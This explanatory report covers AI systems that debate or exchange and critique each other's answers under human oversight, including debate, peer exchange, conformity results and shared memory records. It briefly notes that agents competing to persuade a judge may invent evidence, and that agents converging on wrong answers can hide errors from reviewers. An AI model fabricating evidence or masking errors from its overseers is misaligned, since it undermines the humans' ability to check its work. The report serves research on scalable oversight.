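# AI systems that exchange and critique each other's reasoning under human oversight

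## What these systems are and where the idea came from

Several AI language models can work on one question together. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers, points out mistakes and revises its own. A person approves or rejects the result, or audits it later. The idea has two separate histories, one beginning in 2018 and the other in 2023. Researchers have pursued it both to get better answers from the models and to help people supervise work they could not check alone.

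*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which two copies of ChatGPT work on a school arithmetic problem. They have to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy treated the number of rubies as unknown, tried different values, and settled on 40 rubies and 225 gems. The other subtracted 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubled that to get 280 emeralds, and gave the correct total of 595. Each copy then received the other's full solution. The first copy corrected the rubies to 140 but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, and answered 560. After one more reading, it also answered 595.

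Suppose that a third copy had also started with 225, and that a person had to approve the result. A majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer from models that have not talked to each other, would return 225. In an exchange, the copy with 595 can object to a particular step by pointing out that the problem already fixes the number of rubies, so there is nothing to guess. A model whose task is to find such faults is called a critic. The person can then settle the dispute by checking one subtraction instead of solving the whole problem. Whoever decides which answer to accept, human or model, is called the judge.

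The copies in that example had no tools and only read and wrote text. Researchers still call them agents, though the word now usually means a language model running in a loop that lets it plan, act with tools and read the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The loop runs in ordinary software around the model, called the harness, which writes the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the work (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

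Many models write at length while they work towards an answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and users and other agents often can't see it. They can read the visible response, which is the answer and any explanation that comes with it. In the treasure-chest case, the person would be judging visible responses and could not be certain that the model reached 595 by the subtraction it showed.

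### Better answers and better supervision

People often conflate the two aims because the same exchange can serve both. If the aim is better answers, the test is how often the group is right compared with a single model or a majority vote, and a system can pass even if no human understands the exchange.

The other aim is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) applies the term to systems more intelligent than humans. The problem arises well before AI reaches that level. For instance, a competent manager with an afternoon to approve ten thousand lines of code cannot fully check them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) place the difficulty in training, where developers need reliable ratings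 of a model's work but the available raters are scarce or less capable than the model. A method for scalable oversight is tested by whether a weaker judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones more often after reading the argument. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer.

Reaching the right answer and helping a supervisor check it are separate tests, and a system can pass one but fail the other. When agents quickly agree on the right answer, the supervisor has little to go on except their agreement, which would look the same if the answer were wrong. A critic may show a judge exactly where an answer fails even if no model can supply a better one.

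### Adversarial debate, 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began with a limit on how people train AI systems. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, and can reward it. That stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point the flaw out, but the objection may have a flaw of its own, which somebody would have to point out in turn. Their proposal was to let two agents carry this chain of objections and leave the human only the job of picking a winner:

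1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with two agents answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only these answers would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has read four short statements and has not had to read the many other considerations about beaches, flights and weather. If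 both agents debate well, they steer the exchange to the point that decides the question, and an agent that opens with a poor answer loses to one that gives a better answer.

All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues did not treat it as proven and said it would need to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" proves its result only for an idealised version of debate, borrowed from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. In this version, a fast checking procedure H, which returns true or false, replaces the human. Alone, H can settle only questions q that are easy to compute. If a model proposes a solution x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check. This covers problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. If an opponent may then give any reply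 y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x passes the check whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier, ∃ or ∀. With perfect play and a number of turns that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows where this power comes from. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number N, and how many lie below half of N. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob names the false part, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge can expose a false total just by adding, subtracting and checking whether that one number is prime. People are not procedures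 like H, and Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in prose, so the machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they took turns revealing. Before play began, the honest player named the true digit and the liar named a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible false digits. That rate fell to 74.4% when the liar could change digits during play.

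The experiment favors the idea in one respect, because the pixels were real. A liar could mislead only by choosing among true facts, whereas a model arguing in words can also make up false ones. The judge was also a classifier, not a person, and the paper raises the concern that human judges might believe what they want to hear.

"AI safety via debate" proposed debate as a training method, with agents learning by debating each other. Once trained, an agent could give its opening answer without a debate.

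### Peer exchange, 2023

Du and colleagues wanted to get better answers from models that people could already use. Their procedure needs no training and no access to a model's internals. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The program can repeat this step as often as the budget allows. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds. The copies don't compete to win, and the procedure has no judge because they usually end up with the same answer.

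They compared the method to a student who works out the area of a triangle in two different ways. The student has more reason to trust the results if they match, and goes back over the assumptions if they differ. Comparing answers should also help with facts. When a model is unsure of a date, its copies tend to give different dates. An exchange shows them that they disagree, so they can correct the date or leave it out.

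The method scored higher than majority voting in the team's tests of arithmetic, school mathematics and chess moves. In some cases, every copy began with a wrong answer but the group finished with the right one, which voting cannot do because it only selects among answers already given.

Exchanges could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one problem, a concert-goer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One copy correctly answered 40, while the other took 20% off 48 and answered 38.4. After reading the second copy's answer, the first changed its own to 38.4, even though an audience must be a whole number. Du and colleagues noted that copies that had settled on a wrong answer would confidently affirm it and cite their agreement with each other. Agreement between copies is therefore not a reliable sign that their answer is correct.

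### One word for two methods

Du and colleagues called their procedure "debate" and named the 2018 proposal as the most similar earlier work, but noted that humans assess the arguments in that proposal. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) traces "multi-agent debate" to both lines of work and says that some researchers prefer "deliberation" for the newer one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 papers and found no accepted definition. Some researchers expect the agents to reach a common answer, others do not, and others put a judge in charge.

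This report distinguishes two kinds of system. In adversarial debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, and one gains what the other loses. In peer exchange, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. A result about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

Some recent designs sit in between. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps adversarial debate's use of a judge weaker than the models it judges, but the models work together instead of competing. They look for the exact point on which they disagree and examine the evidence for each side. Non-expert models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

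### What a designer has to choose

Someone building such a system has to decide whether the agents pass each other bare answers, answers with reasons, summaries or whole chains of thought. In 86% of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, agents receive each other's messages word for word. In about 11% they receive summaries, which take less computation to process but may leave out the sentence that contains a mistake. One design replaced words with lists of numbers taken from inside the model. This raised accuracy slightly, but a human could not read the exchange until the program turned the final result back into text.

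The systems also differ in which agents read each other's answers. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five layouts: no communication, every agent reading all the others, a chain in which each agent reads only those before it, a central agent that gathers all the answers, and a tree that passes answers upwards. Nearly three quarters of the catalogued designs let every agent read all the others. A chain needs less communication, but an early mistake can spread to later agents. A central agent is a single point of failure. The order in which agents answer also matters, because the first can sway the later ones.

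All the agents may criticize one another, as in peer exchange, or one agent may serve as the critic. The designer can instruct the critic to oppose whatever it reads or leave it free to agree. Elasky and colleagues left the critic free, so the judge learns more from an objection because the critic could have agreed. In about four in five designs, all the agents run on the same underlying model, which makes the critic more likely to share the blind spots of the agent it is checking.

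Of the 97 designs with an explicit rule for reaching a final answer, 46% use a majority vote and 21% continue until the agents agree or run out of rounds. Voting requires answers that a program can count, so it works for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not for choosing between three biographies. Across all 151 designs, 39% leave the decision to a judge, usually another model.

The last choice is the human's role: judging every case, approving actions before they happen, seeing only the disputed cases, or auditing afterwards. Research on peer exchange offers little guidance on this choice because most of it concerns systems with no person in them. Motger and colleagues left out debates in which people take part. Among the remaining designs, those that let a user make the final decision fall into a mixed category that makes up less than 5%.

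The reviewers count about a dozen such decisions in a design, and many papers don't state all of them. When two studies of "debate" have conflicting results, the cause may be a decision that neither paper reported.

### How widely agents work in teams

Use of single agents is growing fast in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

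Figures for teams of agents are harder to interpret. The software company Databricks recorded a 327% rise in multi-agent use over four months of 2025, according to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*, but the figure comes from the company's own customers and is given without a starting level. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a job to worker agents that run in parallel. This is not peer exchange, because the workers don't have to read or criticise each other's work.

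## How agents revise their answers after reading each other

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* follows the peer exchange of Du and colleagues and gives its steps in full:

1. Each agent's first response consists of an answer and a bullet-point summary of its reasons.
2. For the next round, a program gives each agent its own last response along with the others'. If the responses are too long, an extra model call summarises them.
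3. The prompt asks the agent to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice", to examine its own solution and theirs, and to give an updated answer.
4. All the agents reply at once, so no agent sees another's revision until the next round.
5. After the last round, the program counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one.

In the third step, an agent may find an error in its own reasoning, find one in another agent's, or switch to the other agents' answer because they outnumber it. The prompt doesn't specify how the model should decide.

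Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, described the procedure mathematically. Each agent is a point on a graph, and lines connect agents that read each other. N(i) is the set of agents that agent i reads, including itself. In round t, agent i receives Rᵢ(t), the set of answers that the agents in N(i) gave in round t − 1. Its new answer is D(x; Rᵢ(t)), where x is the question and D is one round of revision. After T rounds, the program takes a majority vote. If T = 0, the agents don't read each other, and the vote is on their first answers. The effect of the exchange is therefore the difference between this vote and the vote after T rounds.

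### Who reads whom

Choi and colleagues compared three layouts. In the fully connected layout, every agent reads all the others. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others. In the centralised layout, a single agent writes the updated response.

When every agent reads every other agent's messages, the total amount of reading grows quickly with the size of the team. Five agents read 20 messages in each round, and ten agents read 90. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead let one leading agent consult a single peer at a time, so the number of messages depends on the number of rounds rather than the size of the team.

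The saving from a sparse layout came with little loss of accuracy. After two rounds, five copies of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 73.3% in the sparse layout and 73.8% when fully connected. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 69.9% and 69.3%. The centralised layout did much worse, at 65.5% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama, below the score of one agent working alone. With Qwen, most of the drop came from simple arithmetic, where the centralised team got 43% right and a single agent 81%. A likely reason is that one bad rewrite can discard several correct answers.

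A central agent can help with longer tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, had agents use tools to browse the web, analyse finances and repair software. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work before combining it.

### Why an exchange can leave beliefs where they were

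Choi and colleagues also modeled what an exchange should be expected to achieve. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent chooses its answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. When it reads other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

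An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. Suppose it reads five answers from agents with the same belief, and each answer adds 1 to the matching weight. In a single run, its belief can rise as high as 0.8 if all five answers are right, or fall as low as 0.3 if all are wrong. Averaged over all possible runs, three answers are right and two are wrong, so the average new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6.

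Under the theorem, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. If p(t) is that belief after round t, then E[p(t) | weights at t − 1] = p(t − 1). The theorem requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition.

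A vote among the same agents can do better. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, a majority of them is right about 68% of the time, and adding agents raises this further. For two possible answers, Choi and colleagues proved a bound that guarantees at least 99% with 500 such agents. With more options, the right answer's probability need not exceed one half, as long as it is the most likely answer. These results require the agents' errors to be independent, and the errors of copies of one model are only partly independent.

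Suppose the five agents exchange answers once before they vote. They all read the same five answers, so they all move to the same new belief, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Their final vote is then right about 67% of the time, slightly less than the 68% before the exchange. Each agent is right as often as before, but the agents now tend to be wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer of their mistakes.

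### Exchange against voting

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* used seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This table gives the percentages for five fully connected copies of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | One agent | Vote, no exchange | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
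| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| Completing a description | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Voting scored almost five points higher than a single agent. After two rounds of exchange, the team had lost about three of those points, and after five rounds it scored below a single agent. The agents' average individual accuracy, measured before any vote, barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

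But all of voting's lead comes from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, two rounds of exchange beat the vote by about one point on average. Voting suits arithmetic because wrong answers differ from one another, so the right answer tends to get the most votes. The first vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic questions, so five rounds of exchange must have overturned a correct result on roughly a third of them.

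With Llama 3.1 8B, voting won more broadly, leading on five of the seven tests and averaging 72.4%, against 69.3% after two rounds of exchange. The gap almost closed with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% on school mathematics with voting and 94.0% after two rounds. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

### Newer tests

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems to see what each had compared its teams with. Comparing a team with one answer from one agent makes gains that extra attempts would have brought anyway look like the result of communication. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against several independent answers from the same model. Across 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, the team did no better 74% of the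 time and trailed by 4.2 points on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't measure how often exchange fails in general.

A fair comparison also has to count the text that agents read. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. If K agents work for T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, they use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the written reply's share of the tokens in one separate answer, prompt included. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with Llama 3.1 8B, five agents made 15 calls over three rounds but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. They got 56.7% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions right. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% and used fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

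*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern across 23 models. Three agents over three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever there was room for improvement, but did no better than a vote over nine independent answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy in ten mixed teams from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added nothing. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that performance improved slightly with more agents but declined with more rounds, possibly because the agents kept criticising sound arguments until they abandoned them.

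Besides voting, another alternative to exchange is for each agent to reread and revise its own work alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared this with exchange between copies of the same model. On hard school mathematics, Qwen agents that revised alone scored 61.0%, against 58.8% for agents that read each other's work. For Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 48.3% and 20.7%. With both models, revising alone used less than half as many tokens.

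An exchange can change many answers even when its average effect is near zero. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had only a slight average advantage over voting, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separated the possible causes of revision by starting agents from the same first answer, then having them reconsider alone, see only their peers' answers, or see the peers' reasons as well. Corrections and new errors could again offset each other once the votes were counted. Designers could get a larger gain from exchanges if they could tell in advance which questions would benefit.

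Evidence on stronger models is thinner and covers different tasks. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, layout and task with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The effect of using several agents instead of one ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to a 70% decline on planning, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. That figure is a rough guide because their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation.

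*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 50 questions about political and social opinions. Agents instructed to be friendly expressed strong agreement in at least 70.7% of replies, while those instructed to be hostile did so in at most 19.3%. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent ended on the option it had started with. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the original option was good. If newer models are equally firm on factual questions, an exchange will corrupt fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones, and the result will be close to that of a vote, which takes less computation.

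### How right answers turn wrong

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tracked individual agents to see where the losses came from. It formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. In 21 of the 30 pairings of team and test, the vote was less accurate after two rounds than before, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise. All ten teams lost accuracy on common sense. On general knowledge, a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%, while a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, so mixing models did not consistently raise or lower accuracy.

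Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to give in when no other agent shared it. Some agents held out in the first round and gave in during the second. When the researchers told the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the number of changes from right to wrong did not fall, and in many cases it rose.

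Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derived a formula for when such changes do net damage. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of the agents start out right, the round changes accuracy by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). Suppose a is 30% and b is 10%, so that any given wrong agent is three times as likely to change as a right one. The threshold is then 75%. A team that starts at 60% gains six points from the round, while a team that starts at 80% loses two, because it has so many more right answers to lose. This may be part of the reason why Kim and colleagues saw returns shrink as single agents improved. The formula treats a and b as fixed. In practice b depends on how many others agree, so a right agent in the minority is in more danger than the formula implies.

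Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when agents change their answers, using three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, between 48.5% and 65.4%, depending on the model, already gave their new answer at this point. For agents that reconsidered alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. In many of these cases, then, what the agent read had largely settled its choice before it wrote any reasoning, and a person reading the transcript could easily mistake that reasoning for the cause of the change.

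In the same experiment, exchange improved on the group's first vote by about one point for two of the models and by an uncertain half point for the third. It also increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents that reconsidered alone. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a larger effect on unanimous error, which occurred on 16.4% of questions after exchange, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated.

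When agents come to agree after reading each other's answers, the effect on supervision matters more than the effect on accuracy. A team can remain just as accurate and still become harder to check, because a reviewer who starts with the questions agents disagree on will miss the errors they now agree on. To help with this, a program can store the agents' first answers before the exchange starts and show the reviewer how the vote originally split.

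### Where the theorem stops applying

The martingale result applies to agents that count answers, and it requires each agent's belief to match the average of its neighbours' beliefs. Teams of unequal agents break that condition, but inequality alone does not make the exchange raise the team's average belief in the right answer. Suppose one agent has weights of 4 and 1 for the right and wrong answers, so its belief in the right answer is 0.8, and another has weights of 2 and 3, so its belief is 0.4. After each agent counts both agents' answers, the weaker agent's expected belief rises to about 0.46 and the stronger agent's falls to about 0.74, while their average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues proved more generally that a measure of the whole team's belief remains a martingale even when the agents differ.

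The more serious objection to the theorem is that real agents exchange reasons as well as answers. Batra and colleagues removed either the answer or the reasoning from peers' messages and measured how much each version influenced the agent reading it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning, which the theorem omits, accounted for 69% of the combined effect. In the treasure-chest problem, the other copy's subtraction gave the mistaken copy a reason to change its answer, which a count of one answer against one would not have done.

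Yoa and colleagues contrast the martingale theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion. In that proof, responses reflect an underlying concept that the agents are trying to infer. If at least one first response fits the true concept better than any rival concept, reading it makes the other agents more likely to be right, and under some further conditions the exchange beats the first vote. The two proofs do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about whether a right argument persuades models more than a wrong one does. This is an empirical question, and the changes of answer reported in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* suggest that for small models a right argument is often no more persuasive.

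Agents may also hold different evidence. If they all receive the same prompt, talking cannot add information about the answer, although it may help them use what they have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents different evidence and had them choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six that favoured the right one. Exchange raised accuracy to 18.2%, from 7.7% when agents with the same partial views only voted. This was still below the 25% expected from guessing, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. In only 6% of the problems, every agent mentioned all the evidence that it alone could report. Agents that read irrelevant messages from other problems scored higher, at 24.8%.

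Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the instructions that agents receive. Agents that seek consensus drop informative disagreements, and a strong agent paired with a weak one tends to abandon its own correct judgment. Agents that compete to persuade a judge, as in adversarial debate, may invent evidence. Pairing models could still reduce errors considerably, because different models make different mistakes. The team had pairs of models look for errors in other models' responses. Had each pair always followed whichever member was right, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member.

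In their alternative, two agents are each prompted to add what the other missed, concede correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly, and a judge then decides. If the agents' first answers agree, they skip the exchange. When the two agents were about equally capable, this method scored 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than the better agent at detecting errors over ten runs, on a 100-point scale that penalises missed errors most. It also beat repeated sampling from a single agent with the same number of tokens.

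The gains had limits. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a weaker partner, the pair scored 79.4, below the 81.0 it achieved alone. On school mathematics, where the models already scored about 90%, the method brought no improvement. On a harder mathematics contest, it solved 20% of the problems compared with 13%, a difference of two problems out of thirty. Chen and colleagues also proved that collaborative exchange is at least as good as the other two kinds, but the proof assumes that the agents aim to inform the judge, and prompting them to do so does not guarantee that they will.

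### Rules that favour right answers

If ordinary exchange does not move agents towards correct answers, a designer can try to add a mechanism that does. To measure the possible gain, Choi and colleagues first froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so that later exchanges could not change it. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after two rounds then averaged 82% or more, compared with 76.9% for voting. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer.

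They then used the majority answer as a stand-in for the correct one. Under one rule, an agent whose answer matched the last majority kept it. Under another, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answered again. Both rules raised the average after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3% in that set of runs. This is still slightly below a plain vote, so the rules mostly prevented the exchange from making the answers worse. They also protect the majority answer equally whether it is right or wrong. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a softer version, in which each agent sees the last majority answer alongside its peers' responses and can reject it.

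Another approach is to limit exchange to the questions that need it. In the design by Yoa and colleagues, the leading agent answers alone, and a program checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. If the probabilities indicate confidence, the process ends. Otherwise one peer challenges the answer, and if the leader is still uncertain after revising, another offers support. The system matched the accuracy of full exchange with about 1.3 times the computation of a single agent. The expected gain is at least the share of uncertain questions, times the chance that a consulted peer has the right answer, times the improvement that a right answer brings. If those are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is at least three points. This calculation assumes that the leader loses nothing on average when none of the peers is right, but those are the cases in which conformity does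 harm. The peers also never check answers that are wrong but confident.

An outside check can reject harmful revisions. Suppose a program accepts or rejects every change of answer by the earlier team, which started at 80% and lost two points per round. If the program accepts 90% of the changes from wrong to right, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula shows that the team gains as long as the program accepts fewer than 67.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Even a poor filter could manage that if it has some ability to tell good changes from bad ones. Software tests can check changes to code, and a calculator can check arithmetic.

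## Sharing strategies and findings through a common record

In peer exchange, agents discuss one question, and their messages have no further use once the program has counted the answers. Agents can also help each other without discussion, when one posts a method, a result or some code and another reuses it hours or days later. This suits long jobs such as speeding up a program or training a model, where agents make hundreds of attempts and a test can score each one. The scores also give agents an outside check on which contributions are worth copying, which most peer exchange lacks.

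### Writing, finding and using an entry

A system built for a single agent shows the basic steps. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave an agent a store of strategies drawn from its own earlier tasks:

1. When the agent finishes a task, the same underlying model reads the transcript and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer.
2. The model then writes up to three entries. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a short lesson, worded so that it could apply to other websites and tasks.
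3. When a new task arrives, a program converts its wording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses this to find the most similar earlier task, and pastes the entries from that task into the agent's instructions.
4. At each step, the agent says whether it will use each entry before it acts.
5. After the task, the program adds the new entries to the store. It doesn't remove old ones.

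One test task asked when a customer had made their first purchase from an online shop. Without the shared record, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With the record, it had a hint to look through the whole order history and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of them with the store and 40.5% without it, while processing only about 4% more text. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53.9% with the store and 46.7% without it. On the shopping tasks, including lessons from failures as well as successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. Retrieving entries from four earlier tasks instead of one lowered the rate to 44.4%, which was still above the 39.0% the agent managed with no store. The extra entries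 may have conflicted with each other or been irrelevant.

Irrelevant entries are a bigger risk when several agents share a store, because the agent reading an entry may work under different conditions from the agent that wrote it. *MemCo* (2026) makes this point about agents in different environments. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) studied agents that serve different users. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own, and poor-quality sources limited the benefit. In that system, shared entries describe how to act and which preferences to look up, and each agent gets the preferences themselves from its own user's records.

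*AReaL-RSI* (2026) deals with the problem by splitting each entry into parts:

e = (d, f, c, u, F),

where d is the observed result, f the proposed interpretation, c the conditions of the test, u the remaining uncertainty, and F the links to supporting records. An agent that reads "this change made training faster, probably because it removed noisy data" can then accept the first half and doubt the second. It can also see whether the test conditions resemble its own.

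### Building on other agents' work

In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents three shared folders: one for scored attempts, one for notes and one for reusable procedures. The agents coordinated mainly through these folders instead of messaging each other. In one test, the agents had to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible, and the best known result was 1,363. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,350 cycles after 56 scored attempts. Four agents with shared folders reached 1,103 after 596 attempts.

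The team made over ten times as many attempts, so extra effort might explain the gain. To check this, Qu and colleagues compared sharing teams with the best of four agents that worked separately, and the sharing teams did better on all three tasks tested. Writing notes and procedures also helped an agent working alone, whose best result on the same program was 1,350 cycles when it could write them and 1,601 when it could not.

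On this task, 36% of the team's attempts started from another agent's code, and 17% of those attempts improved on the best score, compared with 9% of all attempts. Those figures don't prove that borrowing caused the improvements, because agents tend to borrow code that already scores well, and it is easier to beat the best score from there. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents working without any sharing found separate improvements that could not be combined, and their best result levelled off short of the full system's. The isolated agents had a shorter run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

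Agents may also need a reason to share. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents training models read each other's files 37 times in the first 15.8 hours, but left no notes for their teammates and took none of their trained models. The operator then told them that the final result would be the team's, and they shared from then on without another reminder. Of the 32 models evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents.

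A record can also show which results other agents have checked. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, ran 13 agents for nearly 12 days with no manager. The agents had to set the internal values of a small language model by drawing on other models, without training it. They posted to Git, a tool programmers use to store every version of a project and trace each version back to earlier ones. A post could be a result, an insight, an untested hypothesis, a report or a verification of someone else's result. Each post u earned a score from the posts v that built directly on it:

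S(u) = Σ w(v), counting only posts v from other accounts.

The weight w is 5 for ordinary follow-up work, 20 for a confirmed reproduction, 10 for a partial one and −20 for a failed one. A post with one confirmed reproduction and three ordinary follow-ups therefore scores 35. Agents could not raise a post's score by extending the post themselves.

The record grew to 1,703 posts, and the best result came from a chain of 145 posts by 15 accounts. The record also contained 165 verifications, none of which reported a failure. Rerunning the same code on the same hardware gives an identical score, so a verification confirms the score but doesn't show that the method works beyond the 200 texts used for scoring. The first 18 scored posts accounted for about 98% of the total improvement. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable team without the record, so they could not measure how much the record helped.

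### Anthropic's automated researchers

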